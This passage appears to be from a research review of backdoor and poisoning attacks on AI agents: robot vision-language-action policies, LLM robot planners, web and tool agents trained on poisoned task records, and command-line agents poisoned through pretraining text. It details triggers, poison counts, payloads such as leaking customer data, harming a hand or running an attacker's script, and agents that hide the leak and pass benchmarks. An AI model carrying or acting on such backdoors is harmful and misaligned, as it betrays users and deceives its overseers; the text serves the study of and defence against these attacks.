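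The unpoisoned model, in the top row of the table, also did much worse when the strange word was in the command, so the experiment fails the third condition in *TrojDRL*, that a trigger should hardly affect a normally trained agent. The single poisoned episode therefore explains a drop of about 21 percentage points, from 27.8% to 6.7%, and not the whole fall from 50%.

LeRobot's community collection held about 22,900 episodes, so an attacker who needed the same 1% share would have to contribute about 230 poisoned ones. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the attack would work at that scale.

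### A phrase that starts a whole task

*AttackVLA*, a benchmark that compares attacks on three VLA models, also tested whether a trigger could start a long sequence of movements, which is harder to learn than holding one position. The trigger in its BackdoorVLA attack combines a marked phrase in the command with an object in the scene, whereas GoBA uses an object alone. The attacker poisons 4% of the demonstrations, or about two per LIBERO task. Each poisoned demonstration contains both the phrase and the object, and its movements come from a sequence picked at random from the same suite.

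Triggered robots carried out the attacker's sequence in 75% of runs with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA and 48% with π0-fast. SpatialVLA adds information about three-dimensional positions, and π0-fast is a variant of π0 that trains more efficiently. Averaged over the three models, the rate was 81.5% on LIBERO-Object but 28% on LIBERO-Long. *AttackVLA* attributes the drop to the variety of long tasks, which a few poisoned examples cannot cover. OpenVLA's rate on LIBERO-Long rose with more poisoning, from 8% at 2% poisoning to 19% at 4% and 49% at 10%.

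The phrase worked better without the object. The table shows how often OpenVLA completed the attacker's sequence with each kind of trigger.

| LIBERO suite | Object only | Phrase only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial | 79.3% | 98.4% | 90.0% |
| Goal | 5.3% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Long | 17.9% | 47.0% | 19.2% |

The difference is largest on LIBERO-Goal, where only the command distinguishes the tasks, so a phrase in the command may be easier to connect with a new goal than an object on the table. That can't be the whole explanation, because the phrase alone reached only 11.7% on the same suite with π0-fast. Objects can also work well as triggers on this suite, as GoBA's did with π0, but GoBA used more poison and required the robot to pick the object up, whereas in BackdoorVLA the object is only a signal.

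Across all three models, the phrase alone reached 66.7%, both cues together 58.4% and the object alone 46.2%. *AttackVLA* suggests that the two cues interfere with each other during training.

*AttackVLA* trained two backdoored versions of π0-fast for a physical arm. When triggered, one was meant to drop a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish can, and the other to put it on a plate. They succeeded in 50% of triggered trials on average, and completed normal tasks in 60% of trials without the trigger. The attack was nearly as reliable as normal operation, as it was on the physical arm of Huang and colleagues.

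These scores do not settle whether BackdoorVLA redirects the robot's goal or replays a recording, since either could meet the success measure.

### One action at a chosen moment

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the payload as small as possible. When triggered, the robot opens its gripper and drops whatever it is holding. An attacker can reuse this payload in many tasks because most involve carrying something. In the poisoned demonstrations, the recorded gripper command switches from closed to open once the trigger appears. It stays open for several steps because the model learns from overlapping stretches of movement, and changing isolated steps could give it contradictory examples.

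In the simulated tests, the trigger was a red dot in the corner of the camera image, the word "carefully" at the end of the command, or both. It appeared when the arm had lifted an object past a set height, and the attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. With 5% of the demonstrations poisoned, each version worked at least 99% of the time on average. With 0.31% poisoned, or about one demonstration in a set of 432, the dot worked in 98.7% of runs but the word in only 31.2%.

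That 31.2% is an average over three separately trained models, and the spread is so wide that their results must have differed greatly. The numbers fit one model that learned the trigger and two that hardly responded to it. At 1.25% poisoning, they fit two models that learned it and one that did not. With very little poison, chance in the training run seems to decide whether a word becomes a trigger. Bühler and Schutera trained only one model for each number of poisoned episodes, so we cannot tell from their results how much chance mattered.

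*DropVLA* and *AttackVLA* appear to disagree about words and objects mostly because they tested different amounts of poison. Words worked well in both studies when 4% or 5% of the demonstrations were poisoned. However, when *DropVLA* moved models trained on LIBERO-Spatial to LIBERO-Goal without further training, the dot still worked in 96% of usable runs, while the word worked in under 1%. In a model trained with both cues, removing the word made no difference, but removing the dot nearly eliminated the attack. An attacker who trains with two cues therefore can't assume that the robot will need both.

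The test of the trigger word is also somewhat artificial. The word appears in the command halfway through the run, after the arm has lifted the object, but a person would normally give the whole command at the start.

The gripper attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials on a real arm with a blue cube as the trigger. Xu and colleagues link this result to a weakness they had seen in simulation, where moving the dot from the corner to the centre of the image reduced the dot-only backdoor's success rate to 0.5%. The cube's position in the image also changes as the robot and its camera move.

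### When a language model writes the plan

In some robots, a language model turns a command like "make coffee" into a list of steps, such as finding the cup and picking it up, and the robot has a ready-made skill for each step. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked planners of this kind in *MuTRAP*.

MuTRAP is designed for a setting where the language model runs on a central server and the attacker cannot change it. The robot's developer adapts the model to a kitchen or a warehouse by training a soft prompt, a small set of numerical values that the system feeds to the model with each request. MuTRAP puts the backdoor in those values. An attacker could do this by supplying the training data or running the training for the developer.

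The attack uses several trigger words, any of which sets off the payload, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat one suspicious word. To find them, the method reserves space in the request for a word made of two tokens, the fragments in which language models process text. For each of the two positions, it keeps a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. It repeatedly draws a word using these probabilities, measures how readily the model responds with the attacker's plan, and adjusts the probabilities to favour tokens that work better. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so the method calculates the adjustments using a smooth approximation of the draw. Finally, the attacker draws as many words as needed using the final probabilities and trains the soft prompt on a mixture of clean requests and requests that contain the triggers.

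Al Nahian and colleagues attacked seven planners: GPT2-Large, GPT-J-6B, two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B and two smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1. With two triggers per planner, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. In another test, each trigger was linked to a different harmful plan, and both worked 99.1% of the time.

The success rate is the average share of the attacker's steps that appear in the written plan. The main test has three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. A plan with only the first two would score two-thirds, even though a harmless cooking plan might also contain them. The averages are so close to 100% that partial plans cannot have added much to them. No robot carries out the plans in this test, so the rate measures only what the planner writes.

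The accuracy on clean requests, at least 99.4%, is also a narrow measure, because it counts any plan without a harmful step as correct, even if the plan would fail. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore used VirtualHome, a household simulator, to run plans that five of the planners produced for clean requests. The backdoored planners completed between 44.5% and 70.7% of the tasks on average, slightly more than their unpoisoned versions. Success rates on some individual tasks changed much more. For Llama-2, success at reading a book fell from 91% to 70%, while success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%.

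Learning the triggers matters most when there are many of them. With ten hand-picked or random triggers, GPT2-Large produced the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of tests where the extra word was not a trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues suspect that the model could not distinguish these unrelated triggers from ordinary words, and so learned to respond to almost any extra word in that position. With ten learned triggers, this false-trigger rate fell to 2.5%, and even the least effective trigger had a 97.5% success rate. The learned triggers come from the same set of probabilities, so they share something the model can detect.

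In the main tests, the payload is the same text whatever the user asks for, so for the planner it is a fixed action. The robot still has to find the knife and adjust its grip to carry out the plan, so its behaviour is closer to goal redirection. The demonstration on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base, mixed the attacker's steps with the user's. When asked to serve an apple, with a made-up trigger word at the end of the command, the robot put a toy apple on the cutting board, then took a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a model hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it gives no success rate.

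*Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes the same kind of demonstration with a two-letter trigger. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use one that a third party trained for kitchens or warehouses.

### Corrupting the plan without changing the planner

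An earlier attack targeted robot planners through the examples in their prompts. In ProgPrompt, a language model sees a few sample tasks with matching programs and then writes a program for a new household task. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned half of those samples. If the user's command contained a common verb such as "put" or "give", the model tended to add a call to a function with a harmless-sounding name. The attacker had hidden extra code in that function that made the robot throw away a blue phone if it saw one.

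The attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases with both the trigger word and the phone present. Without the trigger word, the model still wrote the corrupted program 7.5% of the time. The attack lowered ProgPrompt's success rate on normal tasks only slightly, from an already low 18% to 16%. Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a self-driving vehicle in a closed test area. The vehicle hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten trials with a printed trigger image in view, and in none without the image.

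No weights change in this attack, so it is closer to prompt injection combined with tampered software than to a backdoor in a model.

*TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) interferes one step later. A language model plans the robot's task and passes the names of the objects to a vision model, which locates them in the camera image. The attacker inserts another vision-language model between the two. It changes the names when a trigger object, such as a yellow CD, is in view. An order to put rubbish in a bin can become an order to put it in a person's hands or wherever the vision model locates "person". Other versions swap the two objects, or repeat the first name so that nothing moves.

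This attack fits the formula for goal redirection almost literally, because an unmodified robot receives ℓ† in place of ℓ. The best version of the added module was an ordinary GPT-4o with special instructions, so its weights had no backdoor either. A small model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned to serve as the module did much worse, succeeding in 17% of trials on a real robot arm.

With GPT-4o, replacing the target object worked in 44% of trials on the real arm (averaged over four vision models) and 90% in simulators. The results on the real arm varied with the robot's ability. The attack succeeded in 83% of trials with the vision model that completed 89% of the user's tasks, and in none with the one that completed 31%.

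### Easier to redirect, and easier to read

An attacker can give a robot a coherent new goal more easily through its plan than through its movements. The attacker has to change only a few words, because the robot's existing skills handle reaching, grasping and correcting errors. BackdoorVLA has to teach the model the movements themselves, which is why it struggles with long tasks. But much of the advantage of attacking the plan disappears once a robot has to act. MuTRAP's rates of 97% and above are for written steps, while TrojanRobot's 44% on a real arm is no better than BackdoorVLA's 50%. Unlike poisoned demonstrations, a corrupted plan also limits the attacker to skills the robot already has.

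A person can also notice a corrupted plan more easily, because the plan is text that people can read before the robot moves. A reader would likely object to a step that cuts a hand, and the MuTRAP group has built PROTEA, which uses a language model to check plans for unsafe steps. Reading helps less when the harm is not in the text. Liu and colleagues asked five Python developers to inspect 20 corrupted programs from a related image-reasoning system. None found anything suspicious while the contents of the attacker's function were hidden. With all the code visible, they detected 65% of the programs, after checking for an average of 15 minutes. TrojanRobot leaves even less to find in the plan, because it changes the object names after the planner has finished.

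When the attacker corrupts movements directly, there is no plan to inspect, so an observer might see the smolVLA arm stop in an odd position or the BackdoorVLA arm reach for the wrong object only after the robot has started to move. *DropVLA* gives even less warning. In successful runs with the red dot, the gripper opened within about 10 milliseconds on average, and the falling object could look like an ordinary slip.

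The trigger word is visible in both kinds of robot, but filters that read commands have had limited success. *AttackVLA* used a language model to screen commands for triggers, which reduced BackdoorVLA's success on OpenVLA only from 75% to 55%. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that looks for out-of-place words, but it caught only 2 of 20 poisoned commands, probably because the triggers were ordinary colour names. An invented word like the one in the smolVLA experiment should stand out more, but users are also unlikely to say it by accident.

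## Web and tool-using agents fine-tuned on poisoned task records

Agents that browse the web or operate software tools learn from records of someone doing the job, much as robots do. Robot demonstrations often come from a person holding a controller, but because human demonstrations are expensive, developers of software agents increasingly use a stronger agent instead. They run a capable "teacher" model on many tasks, record its observations and actions at each step, and fine-tune a smaller, cheaper "student" model to take the same actions.

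In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of corrupting these records. An attacker can supply bad records directly, or plant instructions in a web page or a tool's output that make the teacher misbehave while the developer is recording it. The researchers call the second method environment poisoning, and it doesn't require the attacker to touch the training data.

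### What the student learns from

The experiments use two benchmarks. In one, τ-Bench, an agent handles customer requests with tools that look up and change orders, while another language model plays the customer. Boisvert and colleagues ran a large Qwen model on 500 retail tasks, ten times each, and kept about 4,000 successful records. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on these records and tested them on 115 other retail tasks.

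In WebArena, an agent navigates websites, including the administration pages of an online shop. The student models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, were trained on NNetNav-WA, which contains about 45,000 single steps, each pairing a page with the action an agent took on it. They were tested on WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks.

Developers have good reason to want such records. Clean ones raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on retail tasks from 23% to 42%.

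In both settings, the backdoored agent leaks data to the attacker's server. The retail agent sends the customer's details, and the web agent sends the user's objective. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls that server. The web agent could not originally call outside services, so Boisvert and colleagues added that ability. They argue that real agents increasingly have it, and that without it an attacker could aim for another harmful action, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved connection.

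### Between 80 and 100 bad records

Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a retail record directly by adding a trigger, a bland privacy notice, to the customer details that a tool returned. The next recorded action sent those details away, and the record then continued to the end of the customer's request.

For the web agent, they copied some of the recorded steps, hid a paragraph about website accessibility in each copied page, and replaced the action with the leak. They kept the original steps, so the student's training data included two versions of each of these pages, which differed only in the hidden paragraph and were paired with different actions.

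| Benchmark | Poisoned records | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | lowest number with any effect |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The counts in the two settings are not comparable, because a τ-Bench record covers a whole conversation and a WebArena record covers one step.

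The jump from 1% to 97% with 20 more records looks like a sharp threshold, but its exact position may depend partly on chance. Boisvert and colleagues' margins of error seem to reflect repeated tests of a trained model, not repeated training. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did repeat the training in *SilentCall*, which planted a similar leak in a small coding agent. Near the threshold, success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The training error was almost identical in all four, so it could not be used to tell which runs had learned the backdoor.

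Boisvert and colleagues also kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their results can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the two separately over 161 training runs and found that it depends on the number. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. A developer therefore can't counteract a fixed number of poisoned records by adding clean ones.

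Two differences could help explain why one agent needed 100 bad records and the other at least 750, though no experiment separates them. The trigger in *SilentCall* is the year in the system date, and each poisoned conversation has a clean counterpart with an earlier year, so the model has to notice one number far from the point where it acts. The privacy notice is several lines long and comes immediately before the leak, which probably makes it easier to learn. Boisvert and colleagues also adjusted all of the model's weights, while Pallakonda and colleagues trained only a small added set.

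### Larger models and natural-sounding triggers

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned retail records (a 5% poisoning rate), the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% of the time on those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The smallest model also learned the backdoor almost perfectly when the poisoning rate rose to 25%. Because the attack success rate was near the maximum for all three larger models, the test can't show whether larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples.

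The backdoor also carried over from retail to airline tasks. Boisvert and colleagues took models trained on poisoned retail records and tested them as airline agents, without any airline training. At 5% poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter model still leaked data in 82% of tests, while the smallest model did so in 1%. At 50% poisoning, the rates were 98% and 55%. The larger model had apparently learned a behavior that wasn't limited to retail conversations.

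The wording of the trigger made a large difference. On the web benchmark, Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger written as ordinary prose about accessibility with a random-looking string of request and session codes.

| Trigger | Success at 5% poisoning | Success at 25% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, 100 tokens | 98.2% | 100% |
| Prose, 500 tokens | 90.9% | 100% |
| Random codes, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
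| Random codes, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the codes are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. The surrounding text may also matter, because the agent reads a web page as a long list of elements full of identification numbers and addresses, where another string of codes hardly stands out but a paragraph of prose does. That would fit with the smolVLA experiment, where a robot learned an invented word from three poisoned episodes, since the word came at the start of a short command.

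The kind of trigger that works best is also the kind that a person checking the data is least likely to question, which helps the attacker. The trigger need not be a fixed passage. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, used triggers such as the names of certain towns, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. It combined these with payloads such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money. The backdoors worked in nearly all triggered tests and almost never without the trigger.

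Poisoned agents look improved, as Boisvert and colleagues emphasise, but only compared with a model that has had no fine-tuning. Training on clean records brings at least as much improvement. On retail tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 42% after clean training and between 35% and 39% after poisoned training, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A developer without a clean-trained model for comparison would see only that the new data had helped.

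### Letting the teacher record the attack

In environment poisoning, the attacker needs no access to the dataset, but the attack works only if the teacher comes across the planted text, follows it, and produces a record that the developer keeps.

In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controls one of the agent's tools, which appears to log information for legal compliance but returns instructions to pass on the customer's details. In the WebArena version, the page contains a hidden message that AI agents can't see the content until they register their goal at a certain address. When the teacher complies, its record shows an agent reading the instructions and sending the data, and the student learns from that record as it would from any other.

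Developers do filter such records. For the web data, Boisvert and colleagues followed the NNetNav method, in which many copies of a Llama model, each with a different personality, explore websites without a set task. After every four steps, another copy reads a summary of the explorer's actions and writes a goal that would explain them. Another copy then scores how well the steps fit that goal, and the developer keeps only the records with high scores.

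Poisoned records got through both stages. One likely reason is that the goal comes after the actions, so an odd detour early in a record doesn't violate any instruction, and the labelling model can describe the rest. The retail filter is easier to pass because it keeps every record in which the agent completed the customer's request, and the leak doesn't stop the agent from completing it.

The final datasets contained 200 poisoned records out of about 4,000 for τ-Bench (5%) and 1,242 out of about 54,000 for WebArena (2.3%). Both numbers are well above the amounts that were enough in the direct attack. However, the researchers themselves placed the text in the pages. On the open web, an attacker would need to control enough pages that a developer's explorers happened to visit, and the experiment did not measure how many that would be. Someone who runs a popular tool might be better able to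 poison the records than someone who runs a few websites.

### Is this just prompt injection?

At test time, the student received the same planted text as the teacher, including the instructions. An unmodified agent might also follow those instructions, which would make the result an ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues raised this objection and tested it by giving the text to the student models before fine-tuning.

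| Benchmark | Obeyed the text before fine-tuning | Obeyed it after fine-tuning on poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 41% | 91.65% |

The text was the same before and after fine-tuning, so the increase must come from a change in the model's weights. An attacker who poisoned the recording environment would have turned an injection that usually fails into one that nearly always works in every copy of the student, which prompt injection alone can't do.

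The study doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the poisoned records, because it compares the poisoned student with one that had no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning of any kind changes these models a great deal. The Llama model completed 0.6% of the web tasks before training and 16% afterwards. Clean training might have made the student better at using tools, and so better at carrying out a planted instruction to use one. Or it might have made the student concentrate on the user's task and ignore the planted text. Showing the same text to a student trained on clean records would measure this effect, but the study doesn't report such a test. The poisoned records probably account for most of the rise, since the student saw hundreds of examples of an agent obeying this very text.

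Pallakonda and colleagues did include such a control. Their clean-trained model never leaked data in 1,000 triggered tests, while the poisoned model leaked data in at least 99.6%. However, their trigger was a date, which contains no instruction for a clean model to follow.

The experiment also leaves open whether a harmless trigger would be enough. Boisvert and colleagues describe the planted text as having two parts, a trigger and the instructions that make the teacher misbehave. Ideally, an attacker would need both during recording but only the trigger after deployment. In the test, one text served as both, so the attacker still has to show the deployed agent the suspicious text, which a filter might find. The result is best described as a learned weakness for a particular prompt injection, between an injection and a backdoor.

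Boisvert and colleagues conclude that environment poisoning can make models more vulnerable to prompt injection, but they tested only the injected text used in training. If the student model had learned to obey planted instructions in general, the attack would be considerably worse, because other attackers could exploit the model with their own texts.

### Do some kinds of agent give in more easily?

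Boisvert and colleagues tested one kind of payload on two kinds of agent. Feng and colleagues compared four kinds of agent, each with its own payload: the question-answering agent gives a wrong answer, the coding agent deletes a database, the web agent buys the wrong item, and the driving agent does something unsafe, such as stopping suddenly.

The difference between tasks is clearest for BadChain, an attack on the agent's planning. With five open-weight models, it succeeded in 92% to 98% of driving tests but only 12% to 22% of coding and question-answering tests. Feng and colleagues argue that small errors build up in driving because each bad decision changes the situation the agent faces next, whereas a bad intermediate step in a written answer often has little further effect.

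The kind of agent only partly explains how often attacks succeeded. On the web tasks, the same attack succeeded in more than 97% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in none with GPT-4o mini and a Qwen model. Without any attack, the driving agents completed only about 40% to 64% of their tasks, compared with at least 96% for the web agents, so some of the driving agents' unsafe behaviour may have been ordinary error. Feng and colleagues put more weight on where an attack enters, and attacks through memory were usually the most successful. Their figures for how often a trigger "persists" in GPT models, from 44% to 78%, are these same success rates averaged by point of entry.

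The comparison offers little guidance on poisoned training records. Only BadAgent began as an attack on fine-tuning data, and it succeeded in only 7% to 10% of coding tests, 10% to 24% of question-answering tests and 20% to 27% of driving tests. But Feng and colleagues built all seven attacks as changes to one component of a running agent, so these results may be a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning on poisoned records.

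### The agent that shops for one brand

The shopping agent that Yang and colleagues built in 2024 is an earlier and clearer case of a changed goal than a leak, which does not change the user's task. When a user asks for sneakers, the agent considers only Adidas.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on examples of six kinds of task, including about 350 from a simulated shop. They tested two versions of the attack, one with the trigger in the request and one with it in the search results. For each version, they added the brand preference to GPT-4's instructions, had it write up to 50 poisoned shopping records, and tested the attack on 100 requests for sneakers.

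| Poisoned records | Attack success, trigger in the request | Attack success, trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Attack success rises gradually here, without the sudden jump in τ-Bench, and five records already have a clear effect. The agent had less to learn because it already knew how to search and buy, so the poisoned records only had to change what it searched for. Attacks on a robot's written plan have the same advantage. The trigger in the search results was harder to learn, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being hidden in an observation. The privacy notice in τ-Bench was also in an observation and worked nearly every time, but it was much longer than a brand name and came with more poisoned examples.

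The shop scores each purchase by how well it matches the request. When the request contained the trigger, the agent trained with 50 poisoned records scored an average of 48 for sneakers, compared with 62 for a model trained on 50 extra clean records instead. The poisoned agent still completed 94% of the requests, more than the clean model's 84%, but it bought something slightly different from what the user asked for. For other products, the two models scored about the same.

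This fits the formula for goal redirection well because the agent behaves as if the user had asked for Adidas sneakers. This changes its search terms, the products it looks at and its final choice. But the redirection is only partial, because the attacker's goal conflicts with the user's only when another brand would have suited the user better.

### A goal replaced or an errand added

Is the agent that leaks a customer's address and then completes the order also pursuing a different goal? In the formula for redirection, an instruction ℓ† replaces the user's instruction ℓ. The leaking agent looks more like

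π†(a | o, ℓ) ≈ π∗(a | o, ℓ + ℓ⁺)

where ℓ⁺ is an extra request, such as "and send these details to this address". The user still controls the main task. If the customer asks to cancel an order instead of changing it, the agent cancels it, and leaks the details in either case.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, draw a related distinction for coding agents. A "truncating" payload ends the user's task, for instance by deleting the files the agent was working on. The attacker trains this behavior by cutting everything after the harmful action from the training record. An "interleaving" payload runs alongside the task, which continues to the end. Here the attacker keeps the rest of the record, so the model also learns to return to work. The poisoned retail records are of this second kind because they keep the rest of the conversation.

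Truncating the task doesn't redirect the agent either, because an agent that deletes the files and stops has no new task to carry out. In the terms used for robots, this is task disruption by a fixed action.

Boisvert and colleagues report leaks and completed tasks as separate rates, which leaves some doubt about how often both happened in the same run. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the combination in their coding agent. In 95% to 97% of the cases where it leaked data, it also made the correct call for the user's request in the same step, and its reply never mentioned the leak. This backdoor clearly added to the user's task rather than replacing it.

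It is more doubtful that that addition counts as a second goal. An agent with a goal adjusts its actions to reach it. If the attacker's server didn't respond, an agent trying to leak the data might try again or look for another way to send it. None of these experiments tested that. The leak in *SilentCall* is one fixed command, and in τ-Bench it is one call whose contents the agent fills in from the conversation. Both are closer to a fixed-action payload than to a task the agent pursues. *AgentRAE* (2026), a study of agents that operate mobile phones, defines its backdoor as one that produces the attacker's chosen action whatever the user's instruction is.

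So the shopping agent causes milder harm than the leaking agent, even though its goal is corrupted and the leaking agent's is intact. A single call can do serious damage if the agent knows a lot about its user. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an anonymous online performer whose assistant has collected personal details over many conversations. A backdoored assistant sends them to an attacker, who combines them with social engineering to expose the performer's real identity.

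## Command-line agents poisoned through their pretraining text

Developers usually keep the recordings used to train an agent private, so an outsider needs some means of access, such as a tool or website that the developer uses while recording. Pretraining text is easier to reach because much of it comes from the public web. However, a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive several more stages of training before the model becomes an agent.

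A command-line agent takes a request in ordinary words and answers with a command for the user's computer to run. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining text can plant a backdoor in such an agent. They trained language models from scratch on web text containing a small amount of poison, turned them into command-line agents using only clean data, and then checked whether the agents would still produce an attacker's command. The most effective version of the attack worked on most requests that contained the trigger, although the headline figure allows 32 tries at each request.

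### What earlier studies had established

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get text or images into a large training set. One relies on the fact that some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so everyone who uses the list downloads the images again. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and serve different images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images.

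An attacker can also poison pretraining text through Wikipedia. Training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in the data even if volunteers soon undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They didn't poison anything themselves, and they found no evidence that anyone had used expired domains to poison the datasets they checked.

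Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, then tested whether the effects of such poison would last. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and gave the models ordinary chat training afterwards. Three of four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made models produce gibberish after a trigger, and another made them repeat the private text in their prompt after a trigger. The third made models favour one product over another or repeat a false fact, but it has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive safety training. The gibberish attack was the easiest to plant and lasted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

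The percentage of training text that is poisoned can be a misleading measure of the attacker's work, because larger models normally train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Pallakonda and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when fine-tuning coding agents.

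If this holds generally, attacks get easier as training sets grow, because the attacker has more places to put the same number of documents. But Souly and colleagues tested their pretrained models before any chat training and left open whether the backdoors would survive it. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the payloads as "low-stakes behaviors".

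None of these studies tested an agent. A backdoored agent has to output one exact command in a format it learns after pretraining, which is harder than producing gibberish.

### From web text to agent

Hu and colleagues pretrained models with the Qwen3 design in three sizes, with 0.6 billion (0.6B), 1.7B and 4B parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The attacker can add documents that make up at most 0.1% of this text, but doesn't know the model's design, how the developer will train it later, or the format in which the finished agent will receive requests.

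The later training was clean and had three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks and the rest general questions and safe replies.
- Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of replies to favour the safer one in each pair.
- Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose answers software could check.

The payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The agent always issues essentially the same command, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the effect on the user's computer can change long after training.

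For each trigger, Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 test requests on topics that did not appear in the poison. An attack counted as successful if the agent's reply contained the download-and-run command. They did not run the commands, but another language model judged a sample of the commands produced by the more effective kind of poison. For one trigger, it rated 98.5% of them as working, and for the other, 93.7%. Each test was a single reply, so the study doesn't cover long sessions in which an agent reads the results of one command before choosing the next.

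### Showing the behaviour or stating it

The poison came in two designs. In the demonstration-based design, each document is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. This resembles the poisoned task records used against web and tool agents, but the attacker has to guess which conversation format the agent will use. Hu and colleagues therefore used 32 publicly known formats and left out the one their own agents would use.

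In the declaration-based design, each document states the rule in prose, as though describing how some system works, without showing an assistant doing anything. One document is written as a note about a routine software change and mentions in passing that a certain location on the computer now calls for the attacker's command. Others are written as manuals, forum answers or changelogs. A language model wrote the documents, varying the topics and styles so that only the link between trigger and command stayed constant.

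The researchers also compared two triggers. One is a string of rare characters that almost never occurs in normal writing. As in a prompt injection, the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a log file.

The other trigger is any file path that includes a certain company's name. Hu and colleagues chose Anthropic, where several of them work, and invented all the paths. People who work with the company's systems might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker doesn't need to reach the agent after training. The backdoor stays inactive for nearly everyone else.

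### How often the command appeared

The table shows how often the finished agents produced the attacker's command when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned with stated rules. Each figure is an average over three separately trained models. Hu and colleagues asked for 32 replies to each request. The "any of 32" columns give the share of requests for which at least one reply contained the command, and the "single try" columns give the share of all replies that contained it.

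| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker may need only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to get into any one of a company's machines. For a single user making a single request, the single-try figure is the relevant one. That figure is still about one in two for the path trigger at 4B, but under one in fifty for the rare string.

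The two measures together also show that the rare string works much better on some requests than on others. If every request had the same 1.8% chance per try, about 44% of them would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. In that 10.5%, the command appeared in roughly one reply in six. Most of the other requests probably have a very low chance of triggering the backdoor, so repeating them would help the attacker little.

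Without a trigger, the backdoor almost never activated. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command. When the rare string was removed from the rare-string requests or replaced, at most 0.06% of replies contained the command. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger. Benchmark scores alone would not have alerted a developer to the backdoor, because the poisoned 4B models scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3%) and matched the reference command exactly about as often (11.5% against 11.9%).

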